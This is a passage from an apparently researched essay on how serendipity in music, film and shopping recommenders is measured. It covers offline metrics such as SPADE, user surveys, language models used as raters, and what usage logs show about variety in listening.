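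Suppose Ines, the folk listener from earlier, gets five songs. Three are chart hits that the simple predictor would also have suggested. The other two are the desert blues song, which she loves, and the death metal track, which she can't stand. One of the two unexpected songs is useful, so the score is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Some researchers divide by the whole list instead, which makes the score 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Tokutake and Okamoto (2024) report a definition of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?*

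The choice of divisor can change which recommender scores higher. Suppose a second recommender gives Ines a list of five songs, all unexpected, and she likes two. It scores 0.4 with either divisor. The first scores 0.5 if we divide by the number of unexpected songs, but only 0.2 if we divide by the length of the whole list. Dividing by unexpected songs gives the success rate of those songs, while dividing by the whole list gives the share of songs that were happy surprises, which is closer to what Ines would notice.

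The score also depends on which simple predictor is used. If it suggests popular songs, a rare B-side by Ines's favourite singer counts as unexpected, even though it would not surprise her. If it suggests more of what she already plays, the B-side becomes predictable and a chart hit may count as unexpected. Vente and colleagues therefore call the score ambiguous.

The hidden history causes a worse problem, because it contains only what Ines found while the service was keeping the log. If she never came across the desert blues band, its song isn't there, and the formula counts the recommendation as useless even though she would have loved it. The formula therefore tends to miss items that are hard to find alone, and that difficulty was part of what made an encounter feel fortuitous to the users Binst and colleagues interviewed. In 2010 Kawamae suggested measuring the difficulty directly, as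 the time between the recommendation and the moment the user would have found the item without help. Vente and colleagues point out that this requires dated records of unaided discovery, which hardly any service has.

### Distance and rarity

Other metrics score unexpectedness without a simple predictor, either as distance from the user's history or as rarity.

One common distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index, applied to the labels on two items. If a song in Ines's history has the labels folk, acoustic and British, and a new song has blues, acoustic and Malian, they share one of five labels, so the distance is 0.8. Researchers then use either the new song's average distance to everything in her history or its distance to the nearest item. Rarity is usually the negative logarithm, in base 2, of the share of users who have played the item. A song that half of all users have played scores 1,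 and a song that one in a thousand has played scores about 10.

A recommender can easily score well on both distance and rarity without offering a serendipitous find. The death metal track is far from everything Ines plays, so it gets a high distance score. So does a global hit in a genre she ignores, even if she has often heard it in shops. An incompetent home recording with three listeners gets a high rarity score, and so does the predictable B-side.

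Vente and colleagues found that an algorithm that picked articles at random from MIND, a dataset of news reading, had almost no accuracy but beat every serious algorithm on a distance metric. Its rarity score was infinite, presumably because some of its picks had no readers in the training data. It also came first on a metric modelled on Ge and colleagues' 2010 formula, but this isn't a fair test of the formula because the metric leaves out usefulness. With usefulness included, nearly all the random picks would have added nothing to the score.

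### SPADE

SPADE, which Vente and colleagues presented at a workshop in September 2026, combines distance and rarity and gives credit only for correct recommendations.

1. Give each item a popularity between 0 and 1, by dividing its number of uses by that of the most popular item.
2. Give each item a similarity to the user's history. For every item in the history, compare the number of people who used both items with the number expected by chance, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Add up the results and rescale them so that the most similar item gets 1 and the least similar gets 0.
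3. Plot all the items with popularity on one axis and similarity on the other, and find the user's Pareto frontier. This is the set of items that no other item beats on both measures at once.
4. For each recommendation that appears in the user's hidden history, measure the straight-line distance to the nearest item on the frontier.
5. Average these distances for each user, then average across users.

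Vente and colleagues chose the logarithm in the second step, known as pointwise mutual information, because it tends to be lower for popular items. With a measure that favours popular items, a single song could score highest on both axes, and the frontier would shrink to a point. They also add 1 to both numbers in the ratio, so that a pair of obscure items with one shared fan doesn't get an unreasonably high value, and they set negative values to zero.

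With invented numbers, Ines's songs might look like this:

| Song | Popularity | Similarity | Distance from frontier | In her hidden history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart hit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| Famous folk song | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | No |
| Favourite singer's rare B-side | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Lesser-known folk song | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Desert blues song | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Death metal track | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | No |

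The death metal track is furthest from the frontier but gets no credit because she never played it. A recommender that suggested all six songs would score about 0.35, the average of 0.14 and 0.57.

Vente and colleagues ran five algorithms on five datasets covering films, news and research papers, with up to 10,000 users in each. They included two deliberately bad algorithms, one that picked at random and one that recommended whatever was popular. SPADE ranked these two last on every dataset, which is what the researchers wanted to show.

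However, SPADE ranked the five algorithms in the same order as plain accuracy did on every dataset, so using it would not have changed anyone's choice among them. When two algorithms swapped places in accuracy on the research papers, they swapped places in SPADE too. SPADE probably follows accuracy because it counts users with no correct recommendations as zero. (Otherwise the random algorithm would have done well, because its few correct recommendations can fall anywhere on the plane.) The score then depends heavily on how many users get at least one correct recommendation, and accurate algorithms achieve this for more users. None of the five was designed for serendipity, so an algorithm that was might still rank differently on SPADE than on accuracy.

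Vente and colleagues also didn't ask any users. Their main example is a viewer who mostly watched drama, crime and thrillers, and whose hidden history included *Retroactive*, an obscure science fiction film from 1997. SPADE gives the film that viewer's highest score. They treat the viewing as proof that the film was relevant, but the viewer may have hated it, or may have looked for it after a friend recommended it.

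### Checking the scores against people

The largest check of serendipity metrics against users' own ratings is *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Between December 2017 and March 2018, the researchers showed users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, one recommended product each. Users rated from 1 to 5 how unexpected, novel and timely the product was, how well it matched their interests, and how much it was "a pleasant surprise". Chinese has an everyday word for a pleasant surprise, so the researchers could ask about serendipity almost directly. They kept 11,429 responses and compared them with 22 scores computed from logs.

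The best log score had a correlation of 0.13 with how unexpected people found the product, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For serendipity the results were worse:

| Score | Correlation with reported serendipity |
|---|---|
| Rarity scores | −0.045 to −0.010 |
| Best score from logs alone | 0.04 |
| Best distance score × the user's own relevance rating | 0.62 |
| Best distance score × the user's own relevance and timeliness ratings | 0.72 |

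Chen and colleagues conclude that full metrics, which combine all these components, can estimate serendipity well. But the improvement comes from users' answers to the same survey. Someone who has just agreed that a product suits her and arrived at the right moment is likely to agree that it was a pleasant surprise. A service that has only logs of user behavior would have to guess those answers.

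Popular items can still be unexpected. When Chen and colleagues compared four algorithms, the one that recommended the most-clicked product gave people the most unexpected and least serendipitous recommendations. This makes sense on a shopping app, where a bestselling pushchair will surprise somebody who has no children.

The log scores did better at comparing whole algorithms, since averaging over thousands of people removes a lot of noise. Nine of them matched users' judgments of which algorithms gave more unexpected recommendations. For serendipity, only scores that included the users' own relevance ratings matched their judgments. Chen and colleagues looked at single recommendations, so they did not test formulas for whole lists, such as the one from 2010.

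More elaborate formulas don't seem to help much. Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, tested four that combine several measures against ratings from Taobao shoppers and film viewers. The best, SOG, adds up relevance, diversity, rarity and distance from the user's history. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.05 for shoppers and 0.06 for film viewers. This is a bad sign for SPADE, which also combines distance and rarity, although its requirement that recommendations be correct may make a difference.

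Serendipity is hard to measure partly because researchers and users may mean different things by the word. *The Dark Matter of Serendipity in Recommender Systems*, by Kotkov, Medlar and two co-authors (2024), examined this question using 2,002 survey responses from 397 users of an article recommender. According to Jiang and colleagues, the paper distinguished "RecSys serendipity" from "user serendipity" and a generalized kind, and studied how commonly cited factors affect each. Kang and colleagues cite it as evidence of a gap between the usual measurements and what users perceive. If there is such a gap, a recommender can score higher under the researchers' definition without users noticing any improvement.

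### Language models as judges

Language models are trained on text about far more films and products than any formula covers, so several research groups have tried using them in place of users. They give the model a person's last ten items and a new recommendation, and ask it to rate the recommendation for serendipity from 1 to 5.

Kang and colleagues found that language models predict people's serendipity ratings better than the formulas do, but still weakly. Without any examples, GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.11 with real ratings on both datasets, about twice SOG's. With five example ratings, it reached 0.12 for shoppers and 0.15 for film viewers. Adding a user's score on a curiosity questionnaire helped raise the correlation for another model, Qwen2.5-14B, from about 0.10 to 0.18 for shoppers, but adding age, gender or broader personality traits did not help. Averaging three models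 and adding extra data produced correlations of 0.20 for shoppers and 0.22 for film viewers.

Even those figures probably overstate the models' performance, because Kang and colleagues tried every combination and reported the best. Their "serendipity" rating for films averaged the answers to three questions about unexpectedness, so on that dataset the models were predicting only that part of serendipity.

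Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, used the same film survey but built their serendipity rating from six questions. Of the four kinds of prompt they tried, the best asked a language model to rate relevance, then unexpectedness, then serendipity. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 47 percent of films as serendipitous, neutral or not serendipitous. They took its average error of 0.85 points as a sign that it could tell serendipitous films from those that were not.

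A program that always answered "not serendipitous" would have beaten it. Of the 2,150 ratings, 1,343 fall in that class, so the program would be right 62 percent of the time. If the program always answered 2 out of 5, its average error would be 0.63. We can therefore learn little from the 47 percent figure, though such a program would be useless for choosing between films.

Tokutake and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to compare six recommenders on films, books and beauty products. No system designed for serendipity came first in all three categories, and an ordinary one sometimes did better. If this result holds up, pursuing accuracy reduces serendipity less than critics think. But the result depends on how well GPT-4o-mini judges serendipity. The researchers note that its average scores, between 2.1 and 2.4, are in line with real users' ratings, though it could get the average right and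 still be wrong about most individual films.

Newer models may do better, since all of these are well behind those available at the end of 2026. But they can improve only so much if the prompt lacks the relevant facts. A model can't tell from ten film titles that a viewer saw the trailer last week or is sick of thrillers. The gain from the curiosity questionnaire suggests that missing information was part of the problem. People's ratings are also noisy, so even a perfect judge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1.

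### Asking people properly

Researchers who try to measure serendipity by surveying users have mostly asked the wrong question. Many use the novelty scale from ResQue, a general questionnaire about recommenders, with statements such as "The items recommended to me are novel". ResQue's designers suggested using it for serendipity too, because they thought the difference between the two words would confuse people. On that scale, an unfamiliar song that bores Ines scores the same as one she loves, and the disco hit from her school days scores poorly because she has heard it before. In the Taobao survey, ratings of novelty and serendipity had a correlation of 0.59, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

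Binst and Smets wrote the Serendiptionnaire to replace it. They held 27 cognitive interviews in three rounds of nine, with people aged 18 to 69. Each person used a familiar service, such as TikTok or Spotify, then filled in the questionnaire while thinking aloud. After each round, the researchers rewrote whatever people had misread. They dropped "superficial" after one woman asked whether the word existed. They also dropped a statement about content with "a negative impact on my life", because people applied it to bad news. For example, a lawyer who was paid in dollars agreed with it after reading about American politics.

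The questionnaire has a separate scale for each condition that can make an encounter fortuitous, refreshing or enriching. Researchers choose the scales that fit the kind of serendipity they want to measure. "Taste-broadening" serendipity, for instance, requires content that is unusual and intriguing and that meets at least one of the fortuitous conditions. An encounter meets a scale if the person at least somewhat agrees with any one of its positive statements, and it must meet every required scale. If Ines somewhat agrees that the desert blues song sparked her interest, differed from what she normally plays and was a hidden gem, the song counts as a taste-broadening encounter.

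A user's answers about serendipity must all refer to the same item. If one video in a session was unusual but dull and another was intriguing but typical, a questionnaire that doesn't separate them would record a discovery that never happened. Asking about each item separately solves this but takes a long time. To save time, Binst and Smets suggest asking first about whichever condition rules out the most items.

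Binst and Smets dropped the rule that an encounter has to be unintentional. Being unintentional is now only one way an encounter can count as fortuitous, because they wanted to include what people find on music discovery apps, even though those people are looking for new music. But the fortuitous criterion has become easy to meet. On a feed like TikTok, users can truthfully say of almost any video that they did not search for it.

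Binst and Smets call the questionnaire validated, and in one sense it is, because they have good evidence that people understand the statements. They haven't yet shown that someone would give similar answers twice, or that a high score predicts anything, such as whether the person still listens to a band a year later. Some statements, including the one about nostalgia, reached their final wording only after interviews in the last round exposed a problem. Researchers also have to adapt the wording to each study, and Binst and Smets advise them to pilot it again when they do.

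Timing also makes serendipity hard to measure. One participant remarked that people may only find out later whether something inspired them. If tastes develop as slowly as Knight's model assumes, a questionnaire at the end of a session will miss some of the most valuable finds.

Still, it offers a fairer way to test the offline metrics. Chen and colleagues compared every metric with a single question about pleasant surprise, and Binst and Smets argue this may have been too crude. They propose testing the 2010 formula against the scales for useful and hard-to-find items, and distance metrics against the scales for unusual and intriguing ones.

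### When a score becomes a target

Logs can show how rare a song is, how different it is from what a listener has played on the service, whether a simple predictor would have suggested it, and whether the listener played it to the end. Researchers have to ask the listener whether the song was a surprise, whether they already knew it from a friend, and whether it meant anything to them, because logs can't show these things.

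A weak score can still be useful for comparing systems, but it is a poor target for optimization. Suppose a service picks songs that a language model rates two standard deviations above average, and the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with what users feel. If the relationship is linear, the expected gain in real serendipity is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations. The best log score from the Taobao survey has a correlation of only 0.04, so the gain would be 0.08. Both estimates are optimistic, because researchers measured these correlations on ordinary recommendations, and a system that optimizes for high scores will find odd items that nobody rated.

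SPADE also has a loophole. In the example above, the recommender scored 0.35 because Ines had played both the lesser-known folk song and the desert blues song. If it stops recommending the folk song, its score for her rises to 0.57, even though she loses a song she likes.

Questionnaires can be gamed too. A service that wanted more people to say they had found a hidden gem could label a row of songs "Hidden gems" without changing the songs. It would be safer to keep the survey out of training, give it to a small random sample of users, and drop any score based on logs that stops agreeing with their answers. This would be a version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising the objective frequently, with the survey supplying information that the logs lack.

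## What users say about surprising recommendations

Users often say that surprising recommendations widened their tastes, but surprise alone doesn't seem to leave them more satisfied. The most detailed evidence comes from two surveys conducted in 2017 and early 2018, one of film viewers and one of online shoppers. The surveys cover the recommenders of that time, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether serendipity makes people more satisfied.

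### Films that viewers already liked

Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, surveyed users of MovieLens, a website where people rate films from half a star to five stars and get recommendations based on their ratings. In April 2017 they emailed 2,305 active users, and 475 gave full answers about at least one film. They asked each person about five films they had rated 3.5 stars or higher in the previous three months, choosing the least popular ones because people were less likely to have heard of those from friends or television. The answers cover 2,146 films, counting a film once for each person who answered about it.

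Users said how far they agreed with eight statements about each film. Six of these covered novelty and unexpectedness:

- **Novelty:** the viewer first heard of the film from MovieLens, or MovieLens influenced the decision to watch it.
- **Unexpectedness:** the viewer had not expected to enjoy the film, would not normally have found that type of film alone, thought it different from their usual films, or was surprised that MovieLens picked it.

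Pairing each of the two kinds of novelty with each of the four kinds of unexpectedness gives eight definitions of serendipity. The other two statements measured whether the viewer was glad to have watched the film and whether it had broadened their tastes.

Seven of the eight kinds of serendipity were associated with broader tastes. When viewers had first heard of a film from MovieLens and would not normally have found it on their own, the odds of a higher answer on whether it broadened their tastes were about 4.4 times those for other films. The exception was films that MovieLens had influenced people to watch and that they had not expected to enjoy. The estimate for those was also positive, but it was not statistically significant by the researchers' test.

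None of the eight kinds had a significant effect on satisfaction. This is weaker than a finding of no effect, because Kotkov and colleagues set a very strict threshold (0.0005 instead of the usual 0.05) to allow for the many comparisons they ran, and some kinds of serendipity covered fewer than 100 films. Six of the eight estimates were positive. The two negative ones were the two that required the viewer not to have expected to enjoy the film. Taken alone, without any condition about novelty, that kind of unexpectedness did have a significant effect: it cut the odds of a higher answer on being glad by about 60 percent. (The researchers counted viewers with no expectation either way as not having expected to enjoy the film.)

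The result on broader tastes is less impressive than the odds suggest, because the statements overlap. Someone who has just agreed that a film was different from what they usually watch is more likely to agree that it widened their interests. Kotkov and colleagues also didn't check whether these viewers later watched more varied films.

MovieLens had led people to watch 437 of the films in the survey, and 302 of the surveyed films met at least one definition of serendipity. From this the researchers estimated that up to 69 percent of the recommendations people followed were serendipitous. They call this an upper bound because they deliberately picked obscure films. It is also too high because the survey left out every film with a low rating, and so excluded recommendations that people followed and regretted. The figure depends heavily on the definition, ranging from 14 percent under the narrowest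 single definition to 41 percent under the broadest. Among all the films that users rated, the researchers estimated that at most 8.5 percent were serendipitous.

Films with higher predicted ratings were more likely to be serendipitous, once the researchers excluded the two kinds of serendipitous film that viewers had not expected to enjoy. This is some evidence against the claim that accurate recommendations reduce surprise, since a recommender that ranks by predicted rating would place those films higher. But the link is weak. Given one serendipitous film and one ordinary one, choosing the film with the higher predicted rating would identify the serendipitous one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. MovieLens also shows the predicted rating on a film's page, so a high rating may have influenced what people expected. Kotkov and colleagues say their design can't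 determine whether recommenders trap people in filter bubbles.

### A product on a phone

The shoppers used Taobao, the Chinese app whose users also supplied the ratings for testing serendipity scores. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) analysed responses from 21 December 2017 to 11 January 2018, almost certainly the first three weeks of the survey that produced those ratings. Each user saw one product's name, picture, description and price and immediately answered nine questions. The researchers kept 2,348 responses.

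The researchers used path analysis, which involves drawing arrows between answers, for example from relevance to serendipity and from serendipity to satisfaction, and estimating the strength of each arrow while holding the other influences on the same answer fixed. The arrow from serendipity to satisfaction had a standardized coefficient of 0.305, so a user one standard deviation higher on serendipity was about 0.3 standard deviations higher on satisfaction. On the five-point scales, an extra point for "a pleasant surprise" went with about a quarter of a point more satisfaction. Timeliness and relevance had direct links to satisfaction that were nearly as strong, at 0.275 and 0.273, while novelty had only 0.075.

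Timeliness was also the best predictor of serendipity itself, ahead of relevance, unexpectedness and novelty. A shopper who generally likes cameras, for example, won't welcome a recommendation for another the week after buying one. Academic definitions of serendipity usually leave timeliness out.

Chen and colleagues describe these links as causal, but they come from one questionnaire that each person filled in at one sitting. People may call a product a pleasant surprise because they like it, which would reverse the direction of cause and effect.

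Their comparison of algorithms is firmer evidence, because they assigned users to the algorithms at random. One algorithm showed everybody the most-clicked product. The relevance algorithm matched each user with people who had clicked on the same things at around the same time. The novelty algorithm linked products only across categories, so a click on a tent might lead to walking boots but not to another tent. The serendipity algorithm used the same cross-category links and also the order of people's clicks, so it could learn that people who look at tents tend to look at camping stoves next.

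The researchers ranked all the answers to each question from lowest to highest and averaged the ranks for each algorithm. An average algorithm would score about 1,174.

| Algorithm | Unexpected | Relevant | Timely | Pleasant surprise | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-clicked product | 1,301 | 1,048 | 1,003 | 1,062 | 1,013 |
| Relevance | 1,178 | 1,169 | 1,111 | 1,143 | 1,155 |
| Novelty | 1,102 | 1,130 | 1,182 | 1,183 | 1,184 |
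| Serendipity | 1,122 | 1,346 | 1,396 | 1,306 | 1,340 |

People found the most-clicked product the most unexpected recommendation and the least satisfying. They were most satisfied with the serendipity algorithm's recommendations, which they found less unexpected than either the most-clicked product or the relevance algorithm's recommendations. The serendipity algorithm had its biggest lead on timeliness, and it beat the relevance algorithm on relevance too. It was probably just a better recommender, since it used information about sequence that the others didn't. The experiment therefore shows that recommendations from outside the category a shopper has been browsing can still please them, but not that they were pleased because the recommendations were surprising.

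More than 17 percent of the people who saw a product from the serendipity algorithm went back to it later the same day, compared with 6.1 percent for the novelty algorithm, 1.0 percent for the relevance algorithm and none for the most-clicked product. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the recommendation caused these visits. A well-timed recommendation is often for something the shopper was about to look for anyway.

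### Why the surveys disagree about satisfaction

MovieLens users looked back on films they had watched, about 60 percent of them within the previous six months. Taobao users reacted to a product seconds after seeing it, before they could have bought or used it. Someone delighted to see an unusual lamp may be less happy with it once it arrives. Memory can also distort the answers in the other direction, because someone who loved a film may later believe they always expected to.

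They also differ in what they compared serendipitous items with. Suppose Ines, the folk listener, gets ten safe songs and rates each of them 4 out of 5. She also gets ten surprising songs. She loves three of them, which she rates 4.5 each, and hates the other seven, which she rates 1 each. The three she loves are serendipitous. If we ask her only about songs she liked, as Kotkov and colleagues did with films, we compare 4.5 with 4 and find a small advantage for serendipity. If we ask about every song, as the Taobao researchers did with their items, we compare 4.5 with an average of 2.8 for the other seventeen songs and find a large one. To decide whether to play her surprising songs, a music service needs the average for all ten of them, which is 2.05 and which neither comparison gives.

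Chen and colleagues adjust for relevance in their path analysis, but they measured it with a single question. That measure is imprecise, so the analysis attributes some of the effect of relevance to other variables, including serendipity.

The surveys probably differ mainly because of how their questions were worded. Kotkov and colleagues built their kinds of serendipity from statements about novelty and expectation, without asking whether the surprise was welcome. A "pleasant surprise" already implies approval, so we would expect it to go with satisfaction. Comparing the questions about unexpectedness is fairer, and on these the surveys mostly agree. In the Taobao model, unexpectedness is linked to satisfaction only indirectly, through serendipity, and the effect is small (0.234 × 0.305 ≈ 0.07). On MovieLens, no kind of unexpectedness significantly raised satisfaction, and one kind lowered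 it.

Other researchers have used different questions. Binst and Smets collected the wordings from seven sets of researchers, which range from the statement "I did not know this book" to questions about how interesting and how surprising a news item was. They point out that these wordings capture different experiences, yet the researchers each conclude that their system stimulated serendipity.

### Lower ratings, better list

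Both surveys dealt with items one at a time, but people usually get recommendations in lists, and a list can be worth more than its average item suggests. In *Auralist*, Zhang, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2012) compared two ways of recommending musical artists in a study of 21 people, most of them students. Each participant named six artists they liked and received two unlabelled lists of 20. One list came from a recommender built for accuracy, and the other from a version that also favoured artists at the edge of the participant's usual tastes and artists whose audiences were more varied than their popularity would predict. Participants listened to short samples of any artist they didn't know, then rated everything.

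| | Accuracy list | Serendipity list |
|---|---|---|
| Average enjoyment, out of 5 | 4.21 | 3.82 |
| Average serendipity, out of 5 | 2.08 | 2.96 |
| Artists already known and enjoyed | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| New artists enjoyed | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Participants who preferred the list | 7 | 12 |

On average, people enjoyed the artists on the serendipity list less, but more of them preferred that list to the other, and two had no preference. This is because a favourite artist gets a high rating but is no use as a suggestion. The serendipity list replaced about five favourites with a mixture of misses and new artists worth following up, which doubled the number of useful finds. A service that ranked the lists by average rating would have chosen the other list. Pariser complains of the same problem at Netflix, which he says puts the safe four-star film first.

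Chance does not readily explain the difference in ratings, but it may explain the 12 to 7 split in preferences. If participants had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time. A bad recommendation in the test also wasted only about a minute of a participant's time. On MovieLens it wastes an evening, so the same person might reasonably choose the adventurous list of artists and the safe list of films.

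### Who likes surprises, and which ones

Seven of Zhang's participants preferred the accurate list, and one complaint about the other list was that it was too jazzy. Researchers have suspected that curiosity explains some of these differences. Chen and colleagues gave their shoppers a ten-item questionnaire on how much they seek out new experiences and welcome uncertainty. Curious shoppers were more likely to see a novel product as a pleasant surprise, and the link between pleasant surprise and satisfaction was stronger for them than for less curious shoppers.

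The second effect is small, though. By their estimates, the coefficient linking serendipity to satisfaction is about 0.35 for someone one standard deviation above average in curiosity and 0.26 for someone one standard deviation below, so less curious people benefit from a pleasant surprise nearly as much. Among the more curious half of users, the serendipity algorithm scored significantly higher on satisfaction than the relevance and novelty algorithms. It also scored highest among the rest, but by a smaller margin that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of serendipity to each user's curiosity, which is reasonable, but the data don't justify giving less curious users none.

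Curiosity makes more difference to how often people report a pleasant surprise in the first place. Wang, Chen and Yang (2020), in *The Impacts of Item Features and User Characteristics on Users’ Perceived Serendipity*, analysed responses from 11,383 Taobao users collected up to 17 March 2018. The data very probably come from the same survey after it had run for longer, so the results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. The more curious half of users rated their product 2.99 out of 5 on average as a pleasant surprise, compared with 2.33 for the less curious half. That gap is about twice as large as the gap for any of the five standard personality traits. Some of it may come from people who tend to give high ratings on every question, whether it is about themselves or a product.

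Men gave slightly higher scores than women, and people over 40 gave higher scores than younger people. Wang and colleagues think young women may be harder to surprise because they browse and shop so much. If so, surprise wears off with use, and the customers who rely on a service most would be surprised least. But the researchers compared different people at one time, so they didn't observe anyone's surprise wearing off.

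They also found that the products people called pleasant surprises were usually in a category the shopper had looked at recently. On average, the time since the shopper's last click in the same broad category was about a quarter shorter than for products that didn't surprise them. But the pleasant surprises were also, on average, slightly less similar to everything the shopper had clicked on in the previous three months. This may mean that people enjoy an unusual version of something they are already thinking about. For example, someone who has spent the week looking at tents might be delighted by a hammock but not by a violin.

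Less popular products also did better, but this is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues counted a product as popular if it had ever been the app's most-clicked item. In the first weeks of the survey, one of the algorithms showed people exactly those items regardless of their tastes. The popular products may have disappointed people because they weren't matched to their tastes, not because they were popular.

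Two smaller studies of music suggest that appetite for variety changes from moment to moment as well as from person to person. In *Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity*, 92 participants rated personalized lists, and making the lists more diverse increased their satisfaction. In *User insights on diversity in music recommendation lists*, 17 participants could set the diversity of their recommendations with a slider. Their preferred settings varied widely, both between people and for the same person on different occasions. A diverse list isn't necessarily surprising, since Ines might know every song on it by heart. But if her appetite for surprise varies as much, a service can't work out what to play her on a given night from a single questionnaire about her curiosity.

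### What people can't report

Surveys have ordinary weaknesses even when researchers ask only whether people welcomed a particular recommendation. Jiang and colleagues warn that respondents get impatient and answer arbitrarily, and Chen and colleagues had to discard about a fifth of their responses as incomplete, careless or repeated. Both main surveys also reached people who were still using the service, so the MovieLens email survey missed anyone who had left because the site kept suggesting the same sort of film.

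Users can only guess what they would have found without the recommender, and their guess depends on the alternative they have in mind. One person Binst and Smets interviewed said Instagram had shown him a hidden gem, a place to eat or drink, but added that he could easily have found the same kind of thing on YouTube.

None of these surveys measures a loss over time, because the researchers questioned each person only once. People also can't report discoveries they never made. If Ines's music service stops playing anything like the desert blues song, she won't miss a band she has never heard of. Her standards may also change. Another of Binst and Smets's interviewees said he expects to find things he didn't know about if he spends long enough on Spotify. If a service gradually offered him fewer such finds, he might adapt, like Di Matteo and Sacco's simulated listeners, and keep giving the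 same answers.

These researchers also didn't ask directly whether people want more discovery than they get. Answers would need careful interpretation, since people can say yes to more surprises without giving anything up. The choice in the Auralist study is more informative because participants had to give up some favourites to get new artists. To find out whether people are losing something, researchers would have to offer the same people such a choice every year or so, keep in touch with those who leave the service, and compare all the participants with similar people who find their music some other way.

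## What usage records show about variety

Usage logs can track the same person for years, unlike a one-off survey. They also let researchers compare people who follow a service's recommendations with people who ignore them. But users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations. A listener who wants variety may use a recommender differently from one who wants the same forty songs, and their logs will differ even if the recommender affects neither of them.

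### Films with and without recommendations

On MovieLens, the film-rating site, people who followed recommendations narrowed their choices less than people who ignored them, the opposite of what Pariser's "you-loop" would predict. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen and four co-authors (2014) tracked users over time and measured how much the films they rated differed in content, using tags that users had attached to the films.

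The researchers dropped each person's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the newcomer's taste, and ratings from the next three months, when people often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. One group had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the other had never taken any. The researchers then compared the variety of films at the beginning and end of each group's history.

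Users' choices narrowed over time, and so did the recommendations MovieLens gave them. But choices narrowed less among people who took the recommendations than among those who didn't. Nguyen told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that watching an unknown film risks wasting two or three hours, and that a confident prediction makes people more willing to take that risk.

People narrowed even when they didn't take recommendations, which suggests that some narrowing is just learning. Suppose a newcomer watches one film from each of ten genres, enjoys three and sticks to those genres. Her viewing now covers 70 percent fewer genres, but she has given up only the seven she doesn't like. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models this process. In its model, enjoying a film makes a viewer more optimistic and more certain about similar films, so she keeps choosing them with or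 without a recommender.

She may also have misjudged her own taste. Her log would look the same whether she gave up on French cinema after one dull film or truly disliked it. Knight's curator makes the same mistake, but here the viewer makes it herself. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to get her to try a few more French films.

The selection problem is serious because curious people may be readier to take advice and slower to settle into a habit. Comparing each group with its own starting point removes fixed differences between the groups, but not differences in how fast their tastes would have settled anyway. Broad tastes could also be a cause of taking recommendations rather than a result. In a later dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), Nguyen reports that people who took recommendations were also offered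 a more diverse selection. Perhaps they followed the advice because their broad tastes had led the system to offer them a better list.

This still fits poorly with the you-loop, which predicts a difference in the other direction. It is weaker evidence about services that maximize clicks or time spent, because MovieLens recommends films by predicting how highly people will rate them.

### Who picks the next song

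Spotify's records suggest the opposite. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people during four weeks of July 2019. They divided listening into "organic" and "programmed". Organic listening covers songs people searched for, saved in their own collections or played from other users' playlists. Programmed listening covers personalized playlists, curated playlists and radio stations that the service generates from a single song.

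To measure variety, they gave each song a position in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists sit close together. They then found the centre of everything a person had played, counting each song once per play:

score = average cosine of the angle between each song and the listener's centre

A lower score means more varied listening. If Ines plays two folk songs that are 20 degrees apart, each is 10 degrees from the centre and her score is 0.98. If she plays a folk song and a desert blues song that are 90 degrees apart, each is 45 degrees from the centre and her score is 0.71. (Both examples assume that she plays the two songs equally often and that they are equally far from the origin.) A count of distinct songs would be two in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

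Programmed listening was less varied than organic listening for the vast majority of paying subscribers. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that recommendations caused the difference. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, such as by starting a radio station from a folk song to hear more folk, and search for themselves when they want to explore.

The two categories depend on whether the listener picks the song herself, not on whether an algorithm is involved. Human editors' playlists count as programmed, while search results, which an algorithm ranks, count as organic.

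The score also depends on how many songs it covers. If the songs' vectors are all at right angles to each other, the score is 1 ÷ √n for n songs, so four songs score 0.5 and 25 score 0.2. A listener who rarely uses programmed playlists will therefore look narrower on those playlists for that reason alone. The data has roughly 700 plays per person, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could exaggerate it.

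Following people over time gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers compared subscribers whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 with those whose listening became less varied. The first group played relatively more from their own collections and less from every kind of programmed source. We would expect this if recommendations narrow people's listening, but also if something else, such as a new partner's record collection, broadens their taste and leaves them with less use for Spotify's suggestions.

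A randomized experiment by the same researchers makes the second explanation more plausible. For one week, they varied the order of songs in Spotify's decade-themed playlists for 540,000 people on the free service. Ranking songs by similarity to the listener's taste instead of by popularity increased the number of songs played, by 26 percent among people with narrow tastes and 10 percent among people with broad ones. If similarity-based recommendations work less well for broad tastes, people have a reason to use them less as their tastes broaden.

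The experiment measured plays and skips, not whether anyone's listening became narrower. To find that out, a service would have to vary the recommendations at random and then measure variety, as Spotify has done with podcasts.

### Varied listeners stay

Anderson and colleagues also looked at who was still using Spotify a year later and who had started paying. They compared people who listened a similar amount and reported each rate in percentage points above or below the average for all users.

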